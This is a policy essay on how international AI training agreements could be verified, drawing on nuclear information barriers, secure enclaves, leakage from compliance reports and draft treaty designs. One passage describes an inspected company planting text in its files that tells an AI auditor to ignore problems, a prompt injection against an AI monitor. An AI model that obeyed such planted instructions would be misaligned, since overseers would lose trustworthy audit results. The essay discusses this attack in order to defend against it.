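According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. The access a state needs to judge whether its adversary is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when inspectors must enter sites where permitted and banned work happen side by side. Satellites can count missile silos because they are large and fixed. But a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one it makes may also learn a company's trade secrets.

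Daley places AI data centres somewhere in between. They are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who checked the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

An information barrier is a device or procedure that lets an inspector see the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. Much of the work on these barriers has been about nuclear warheads.

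### Is there a real warhead in the box?

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to dismantle some of their warheads. One presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspectors need proof, because a state could destroy fakes and keep the real weapons. A detailed radiation measurement could provide it, but would also reveal the warhead's design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this difficulty is one reason past treaties between Washington and Moscow concentrated on missiles and bombers.

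Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. Their device measured gamma rays from a closed container and checked them against agreed criteria for weapons-grade plutonium. It showed a green light if the object met the criteria and a red light if it didn't, and the inspectors never saw the measurement.

Each side had a reason to distrust a device built by the other. The warhead's owner might rig it to show green every time, and the inspecting state might hide a memory chip in it to take the measurements home. The two countries therefore built it jointly. Under their approach, inspectors would randomly choose some units to use and others to take apart. Suppose the owner supplies ten units and has rigged one. If the inspectors take apart five and use one of the others, there is a 10% chance that they use the rigged unit and a 50% chance that they take it apart. The owner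 is therefore more likely to be caught than to succeed, provided the inspectors can recognise a rigged unit.

In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain supplied the inspectors, and a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Designing the information barrier jointly made it easier to accept, but the partners did not fully solve the problem of trusting equipment that the other side had held. A warhead's owner also has good reason to keep any unit that has measured the real warhead, since the unit might still contain data, and the inspectors then cannot take it apart.

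Kowitt and colleagues point out that an information barrier moves the verification problem from the warhead to the barrier. A modern chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show whether someone has added a hidden function. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler.

### Comparing two objects without revealing either

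The British-Norwegian device measured an attribute, the presence of a certain kind of plutonium. Another approach compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, known as the golden copy. The inspectors might take it at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a state would be unlikely to deploy fakes. But if the golden copy is a fake, other fakes will match it.

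Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston showed in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) how inspectors could make this comparison without learning what either object looks like inside. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines zero knowledge as being able to check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals.

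The method sends neutrons through an object towards a grid of detectors. Before the measurement, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700. At another detector, where the warhead lets through 450, the owner loads 550. With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, the total there is 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is usually about 32 either way, so an excess of 150 would stand out.

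The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the golden copy and which on the other object. An owner who has loaded one set for a real warhead and one for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 3%.

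Glaser and colleagues tested this on a computer. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, with Glaser, Goldston and another colleague, demonstrated it physically, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they needed no electronics that someone could tamper with. The experiment showed that the physics works, but inspecting metal cubes is much easier than inspecting a weapon whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

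Kowitt and colleagues use slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. Faster neutrons arrive first, so arrival time indicates energy. The team's circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within time windows that both sides have agreed on, and it discards the rest before anything can record them. A uranium foil of secret thickness hides the true amounts, as the secret starting counts do in the earlier method. The inspectors can still compare the two objects because the same foil affects both counts.

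The circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or test one by one, and sensitive signals pass through only 15 of them. In a laboratory test, it distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium (standing in for the golden copy) from depleted uranium (the fake). Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and they haven't worked out how to certify the detector, cables and neutron source around the circuit. A study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy builds on the same line of research, an encouraging sign that scientists in rival countries can accept the same method.

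### A barrier around a model

Questions about AI models can also concern either an attribute, such as whether a training run exceeded a compute limit, or a comparison, such as whether one model descends from another. A program inside a sealed computer can answer both kinds and release only the result. An article in Lawfare notes that all parties can read the program's code and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need, whereas nobody can check what a human inspector will remember.

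AVERI's test of Gemini worked this way. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), it ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer protected by confidential computing, and the evaluators received only overall scores. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own secret questions. Each side could also hide parts of its own code, because the system can restrict the hidden parts to approved functions that cannot send data out. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, and five rows of test data.

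An enclave could also compare secrets from two states. Trask and colleagues explain this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program outputs who has more and deletes everything else. If an agreement barred each state from training a model with more than twice the compute of the other's largest run, the two could check compliance this way without either revealing how much compute it had used.

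But the enclave protects its contents only if the computer's operator does not conspire with the chip's manufacturer. In the Gemini test, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators had to rely on the chip makers not to conspire with it. That may be enough for a safety test, but not for rival states that distrust each other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to avoid this dependence by tapping the data centre's network, repeating some of the computation on other machines and physically monitoring the equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated computation if they became practical.

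Another problem, which hardware cannot solve, is that the developer may forge its records. Warhead inspectors don't have this problem because neutrons pass through whatever is in the container, but a program that adds up training compute has to rely on the developer's records. The barrier would hide any forgery along with the trade secrets, so the program inside it would need to test the records as well as add them up, for instance by repeating parts of the training.

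Some questions also require judgement. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside an enclave, reads a company's private files and answers outsiders' questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking whether the code did what the papers described, and checked that the auditor noticed when it had the wrong code. An inspectorate could similarly ask whether a training set contained forbidden material. However, the inspected party can plant text in its files telling the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron's system does not prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, so investigators might discover the trick later.

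### What a compliance report gives away

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors examine an unreleased model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as Kimi K2 did. They could report only that the model was below the limit. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit of information on average if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If everyone was already 95% sure that the developer had complied, it conveys about 0.3 bits on average.

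A fuller report would reveal much more:

| Content of the report | What a rival could learn from it | What the developer could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Almost nothing | Nothing specific |
| 2 to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | How much ability the developer gets from its compute | The parameter or token count |
| Main sources of training data | Which data are worth buying or generating | Whether the inspectors misidentified a source |
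| Closest related models | Whether the developer built on another model, and which one | The choice of comparison models |

The number of bits disclosed is a poor measure of their commercial value. Reporting whether a developer distilled its model from a competitor's takes only one bit, but disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit. The lines in the table also reveal more in combination. A rival that knew the compute and the number of active parameters could estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters.

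### Ten questions and a moving limit

Short answers protect a secret only if there are few of them. For example, a rival might believe the model took between 1 × 10²⁴ and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and be allowed to ask whether it exceeds any limit the rival chooses. The rival starts in the middle, at 5.5 × 10²⁴, and learns that the model used less. It then asks about 3.25 × 10²⁴ (below) and 2.125 × 10²⁴ (above). These three answers cut the range to an eighth of its original width.

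Each further answer halves the remaining range. After ten answers, the range is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times narrower, leaving an uncertainty of about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the rival also knows that the model has 32 billion active parameters, it can work out the number of training tokens to within about 46 billion, or 0.3% of the total. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because the rival needs only the answers, which the proof is meant to disclose.

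A treaty could accidentally let a rival play a slower version of this game. It might set one threshold for declaring a run, another for inspecting it and a third for banning it. Members might revise the thresholds every year, or ask for the total with and without a teacher model's computation. Each new threshold or counting rule would give the rival another answer about the same number.

Rowstron limits how much can leak by allowing about 40 questions per session. With four possible answers to each, a session can leak at most 80 bits. This protects the weights strongly, since extracting Kimi K2 at one byte per weight would take a hundred billion sessions. It does much less to protect a number such as training compute, because 40 yes-or-no answers can determine four such numbers to about one part in a thousand. Four sessions could also leak more than the 256 bits of a typical encryption key.

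A secretariat should therefore fix the questions in advance and count all members' answers toward a single limit over a model's whole life. If each state had its own limit, allies could share their answers. Adding random error to the answers would help only if the secretariat gave the same altered answer each time a question was repeated, since a rival could otherwise ask repeatedly and take the average. The secretariat should also respond after a fixed delay (Rowstron suggests 20 minutes as an example) so that nobody can infer anything from how long the auditor took.

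### Filterability

Daley wants negotiators to make "filterability" a design requirement for the whole agreement. By this he means that inspectors can use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they might learn, and that the inspected party can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise to ignore other information would not be enough. The technical body would have to specify what each monitoring method could reveal, limit how long data was stored, and test whether someone could extract protected information by asking many questions or combining the answers with other information.

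Daley cites an experiment on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show leaks can be filtered out across an entire agreement when the adversary is a state. A state can combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power data, hiring records and scientific publications. A series of summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the timing of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The state can also store everything and analyse it again years later with better AI.

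This favours having a secretariat, rather than national intelligence services, collect the data, because an intelligence service could hardly let the inspected party check what it had kept. But the secretariat's reports would go to governments that have intelligence services, and Daley concedes that no safeguard in the agreement can limit what those services infer from other sources. Giving every member the same short report would therefore benefit the United States and China more than a country with no satellites.

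Daley also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. Better analytical tools may not help, because they also make spying more effective. The history of nuclear verification supports his emphasis on politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) identifies domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to strong verification, ahead of any shortage of technology.

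Baker is more optimistic and expects that checks built on AI chips would mostly raise problems that nuclear arms control has already solved. That is plausible for counting chips or recording how much they compute, but less convincing for information barriers, because American and Russian negotiators largely avoided the need for warhead measurements by counting missiles and bombers instead.

### The price of a bare verdict

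A developer that gets only a red light has little basis for contesting it. The inspectors may have wrongly counted a teacher model's computation or misread a log, but the developer can't tell which. The skier Andrus Veerpalu overturned his doping ban only because his experts could examine the data behind the test's limit.

A plain "above" or "below" can also make a finding look more certain than it is. Suppose the inspectors' best estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure could be three times higher or lower. The range would run from 0.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which extends well below and well above the limit, yet the result would still be "above". Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", would raise the most that one report can reveal from 1 bit to about 1.6. That small increase is worth accepting to avoid accusing a developer on weak evidence.

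If the verdict is wrongly "above", Rowstron's system lets the developer give up some secrecy to clear itself. The auditor writes a full report of what it read and how it reasoned, then encrypts it so that only the inspected party can open it. The other side also receives the encrypted file but needs the inspected party's help to read it. The developer could take the report to a tribunal and prove that it is unaltered.

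The arrangement fails when the secretariat wrongly returns a verdict of "below". A developer that has hidden a violation will never open the report to others, so a government that suspects it has nothing to examine. Other members would have to choose between the secretariat's word and the accuser's, as they did over Iraq. The OPCW deals with this problem by letting every member state read a classified report, but that would not work here because the members include the rivals the developer is keeping its secrets from.

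A better arrangement would let a small review panel open the encrypted report when enough members ask for it. The panel would have to include people the accuser trusts, and it should confirm or correct the verdict without publishing the reasons. However, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that accurate records of an AI system's reasoning can disclose a good deal of confidential information as they accumulate. It suggests restricting who reads them, keeping the exchanges short or reporting less precise figures, but each of these would also give the panel less information.

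The review should start early and in private. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after Washington and Moscow accused each other of violations and their joint commission could not resolve the dispute. Once such a dispute is public, governments tend to defend fixed positions. A developer may also be more willing to explain an odd result to a few people in confidence than to answer a public accusation by publishing its training methods.

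## Draft agreements and designs for an AI inspectorate

Any agreement on AI training would have to specify who receives the evidence, who can demand an inspection and who decides whether a state has cheated. Several groups have written designs that assign some or all of these roles. The designs differ most in how much they leave to the United States and China.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers had learned how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles with a commentary on each.

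### A treaty built around two powers

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval for them, while smaller runs would need neither. The draft would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Without this lower cap, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

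Model forensics would have a clear use in enforcing this lower ceiling. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could be legal if the developer started from random weights but would be illegal if it started from an existing model. Fingerprints can often distinguish these cases when the older model's weights are public. Moonshot's additional training of Kimi K2 to produce Kimi K2.5 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 29 times the lower ceiling.

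The limits apply to single runs, so a developer might try to split a long run into several short ones. Inspectors would still have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse a suspicious series. Below that level, the draft relies on unmonitored hardware being slow. Companies could keep chips outside monitored facilities only in groups with at most the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a group of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

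For a declared training run, inspectors would have most of the evidence that an analyst of Kimi K2 lacks. The developer would have to show a technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and both would have to approve the training in writing before it started. Forensic analysis would therefore matter mainly for undeclared models.

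The technical body would have to give the United States and China, unfiltered, everything it received or produced that was relevant to compliance. Each power would combine this material with its own intelligence and reach its own conclusions. The draft also forbids states from interfering with each other's national technical means and offers whistleblowers legal protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues are probably right to expect both powers to insist on their own verification.

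But unfiltered sharing is nearly the opposite of the filterability that Daley recommends. It is also hard to reconcile with another article of the draft, which denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A finished model's weights are surely relevant to compliance, and the technical body might hold a copy, so the treaty would need to exempt weights explicitly from the duty to share. Even then, American and Chinese inspectors would have to read training code from each other's developers to check that it used only approved techniques.

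### What happens when the two powers disagree

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the technical body and appoint its director-general. Either member could veto the body's decisions. The Council would make its own decisions by consensus, presumably including any finding that a state had broken the treaty.

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
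|---|---|---|
| Allow a declared run above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from both powers | The run cannot start |
| Inspect a suspicious site | Executive Council | No inspection |
| Find that a state has broken the treaty | Executive Council | No finding |
| Lower a compute limit in an emergency | Director-general, then the Council | The change lapses within 30 days |
| Use force against a secret AI project | Any member state | The state can act anyway |

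Disagreement would therefore stop a declared run, but it could also prevent the inspection of a secret one. Any member could ask for an inspection. If the Council approved it, the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits to its territory each year. But China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, gives no single member a veto over inspections.

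Suppose American intelligence found signs of a secret training run in China, and China vetoed an inspection. The United States could turn to diplomacy, sanctions and what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take such action as a last resort if it had "credible evidence", without waiting for the technical body to confirm it. The Council would review the action afterwards, but a Council member that had acted could block any criticism of itself.

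Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit rules would deter cheating and limit the misuse of force. That is a good reason to have rules, but the draft leaves the most dangerous decision, whether to use force, to one government's reading of its own intelligence. Governments can misread intelligence, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. The treaty could require the technical body to examine the evidence first, except in an emergency. This need not take long, since the draft already gives an accused state only five days to explain itself.

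### What earlier treaties suggest

MIRI's draft gives two powers the central role because they lead in AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, instead examines what earlier negotiators chose, using a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the two sides to inspect each other. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 4.9% of bilateral mechanisms but 47.4% of multilateral ones.

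It would be impractical for each of 190 states to inspect every other, because they form 17,955 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate.

The counts support this conclusion only weakly. If every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, the percentages correspond to 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, because a detailed treaty can contribute several. Most importantly, the counts measure what negotiators agreed to, not whether the mechanisms detected violations. For example, the IAEA would count as an institutional inspectorate even in the years when it missed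 much of Iraq's nuclear programme.

The database also cannot show whether an AI agreement would be more like a bilateral treaty or a multilateral one. MIRI's draft is open to every state, but its inspections would work much like those of a treaty between the United States and China.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties, so they think it would be novel for a multilateral AI treaty to protect such monitoring. But the nuclear test-ban treaty is multilateral and contains a clause of this kind, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The database may classify that clause differently, and with only ten clauses counted, one such difference could change the finding from "all" to "most". Because negotiators have already accepted this protection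 once, it should be easier to get again.

### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW and the CTBTO. Its main layer would be a monitoring network that used data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and any readings that companies volunteered. In the second layer, inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and go elsewhere when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked. The third layer would be a right to carry out challenge inspections, which unusual computing activity would trigger automatically.

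The automatic trigger is the most original part of the design. States have historically not demanded a challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspect, so the design does not depend on anyone being willing to make an accusation. The trigger would also keep the secretariat from appearing to take sides, since the same rule would apply to every data centre.

However, an automatic trigger could easily produce too many inspections. If the network watched 500 data centres in one country and wrongly flagged each of them on one day in 1,000, it would raise about 180 false alarms a year. To stay within the 20 inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows, it could wrongly flag each site no more than about once every 9,000 days. It would be better for an alarm to trigger a request for records, with an inspection only if the records did not explain it.

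Someone must also decide what counts as unusual, and governments that could no longer veto a particular inspection would argue over that definition instead. That dispute would be easier to settle, because nobody would yet know whose data centre would meet the definition. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the definition to later work, and they do not specify who would decide whether an inspected state had broken the treaty.

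Model forensics could add a useful trigger for inquiries to their network. If a released model appeared to have taken far more computation to train than any run its developer had declared, the secretariat could ask for an explanation without first proving a violation.

### Declaring runs instead of capping them

Daley's model agreement would be less demanding. It would let the two powers train models of any size, provided they declared in advance each training run above a threshold and accepted monitoring. Each side would gain warning of what the other was building.

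National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat jointly controlled by both states would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and data from other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could request managed access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and how they would respond to one.

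This would make the forensic question easier. Inspectors need a fairly accurate estimate of training compute to show that a developer exceeded a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, but to show that it hid a run, they may need only a released model that clearly passed the threshold and matches no declaration. Declaring a run is also much less of a burden than giving it up, so negotiators could set the threshold low. At 10²³ FLOP, Moonshot would have had to declare Kimi K2 even if it had used only a tenth of the training tokens it reported.

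A definition of a breach would settle some arguments in advance, such as whether a teacher model's computation counts, but a secretariat under joint control could still deadlock over whether a set of records was genuine. Daley also accepts that the bargain depends on both sides valuing warning. If a small lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the side ahead would have little reason to reveal what it was doing.

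### Safety institutes, regulators and auditors

Other proposals rely more on organisations that already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, so joint analysis is realistic. Pausing development would be much harder, especially if an American and a Chinese institute disagreed.

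In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. Such an agency could save a great deal of work by checking whether national regulators were doing their jobs instead of examining every model itself. But it would need a way to catch a regulator that was protecting its own country's developers, as Moscow's anti-doping laboratory protected Russian athletes.

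Independent auditors are another possibility. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules for developing and releasing frontier AI can be open to verification and independent audit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now, without waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. With that access, auditors could compare a developer's token count with its internal records, which no outside analyst of Kimi K2 can do. But a state could open its companies to auditors and still hide a secret military project. Governments would also have to decide what to do with the auditors' findings.

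The designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | Who analyses the evidence | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A technical body and, separately, American and Chinese intelligence | The United States and China, by consensus |
| The Uppsala inspectorate | A new international organisation | Not specified |
| Advance declaration of large runs | A secretariat under joint control | The two states, using a definition agreed in advance |
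| Network of safety institutes | Auditors whom the institutes oversee | The network, at least when it decides whether to pause development |

Only the network of institutes would put technical bodies in charge of a decision with serious consequences. But these institutes belong to governments, so the decision might be less independent than it looks.

The choice of method also affects how much human judgement is needed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by a team of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues), examines how to turn broad goals for AI into claims that inspectors could check. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. Interviews and company records would require much more judgement than a mathematical proof that both governments could check. Shih and colleagues note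 that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so some reliance on human judgement is likely for years.

### Paying the inspectors

All these designs require staff who understand how developers train large models. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced people.

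Higher pay could solve much of this problem. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, somewhat less than the CTBTO's 2025 budget. Governments that want to control the most valuable models could afford this, though they might resist paying inspectors several times as much as other international staff. They also would not need 100 leading engineers, because a few experts could design the tests and look for forged training records while technicians ran the programs, counted chips and checked seals. Borrowing experts from governments would be cheaper but carries risks, as UNSCOM's experience shows.

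The pay gap would also depend on what the agreement allowed. MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that companies now pay well for, so many of their engineers would need other work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Some AI researchers could similarly become inspectors. But under an agreement like Daley's, companies would keep competing for the same people.

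### Rules that go out of date

The inspection protocols of the chemical weapons treaty date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its protocols continually.

Compute limits age especially quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall at the same rate:

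limit after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years the limit would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²², the level below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Enforcing that ban would be harder than counting computation, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, embedded auditors and intelligence gathering to detect such work, but concede that small projects could escape notice.

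The draft lets the director-general change a compute limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Changing a forensic test that quickly would be riskier. Flaws like the one in HonestAGI's test can take a long time to find, so a secretariat that replaced its methods every six months might rely on tests that nobody had properly checked. The secretariat could instead adopt new tests quickly but use them only to decide which questions to ask until several laboratories had tried them on models with known histories.

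### Vetoes and the states without one

Great-power vetoes are a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. In the Syrian case, a great power protected an ally, whereas an AI agreement would mainly have to restrain the great powers themselves. Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because no agreement could work without both the United States and China. They rely on each power's own intelligence to make up for inspections that the Council blocks.

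A compromise would let each power order a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory every year without the other's consent. The draft's limit of 20 would protect both from harassment. A state could still refuse to open a site, but that would be a breach other members could recognise without estimating how much computation anyone had used.

Smaller states would have obligations under MIRI's draft but little control. The French company Mistral, for example, could not start a training run above 10²² FLOP until American and Chinese inspectors had approved it. That threshold is low, since the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example used more than seven times as much compute. France could request inspections, raise complaints and attend a review conference every three years, but it would have no vote on the Council. The Council could amend the treaty without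 the other members' approval.

In return, members could buy AI chips, which the treaty would largely deny to non-members. This might persuade many governments to join, though some would see it as a threat. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other states that have significant power or special influence over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Daley notes that even a deal between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Countries that host neither would have much less bargaining power.

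Under a consensus rule, each new Council member would also add a veto, so a more representative Council would find it harder to approve an inspection. Giving smaller states a share in the analysis would be easier. They could receive the technical findings, as members of the CTBTO do, and their nationals could work in the secretariat. French experts could then point out a mistake before the Council acted on it, although France still could not overrule China.

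### The talks in late 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating any of these designs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the current talks to the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according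 to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of these announcements includes a limit on training or a right to inspect models. The planned exchange on testing comes closest, and it could allow joint trials of forensic methods on open-weight models.
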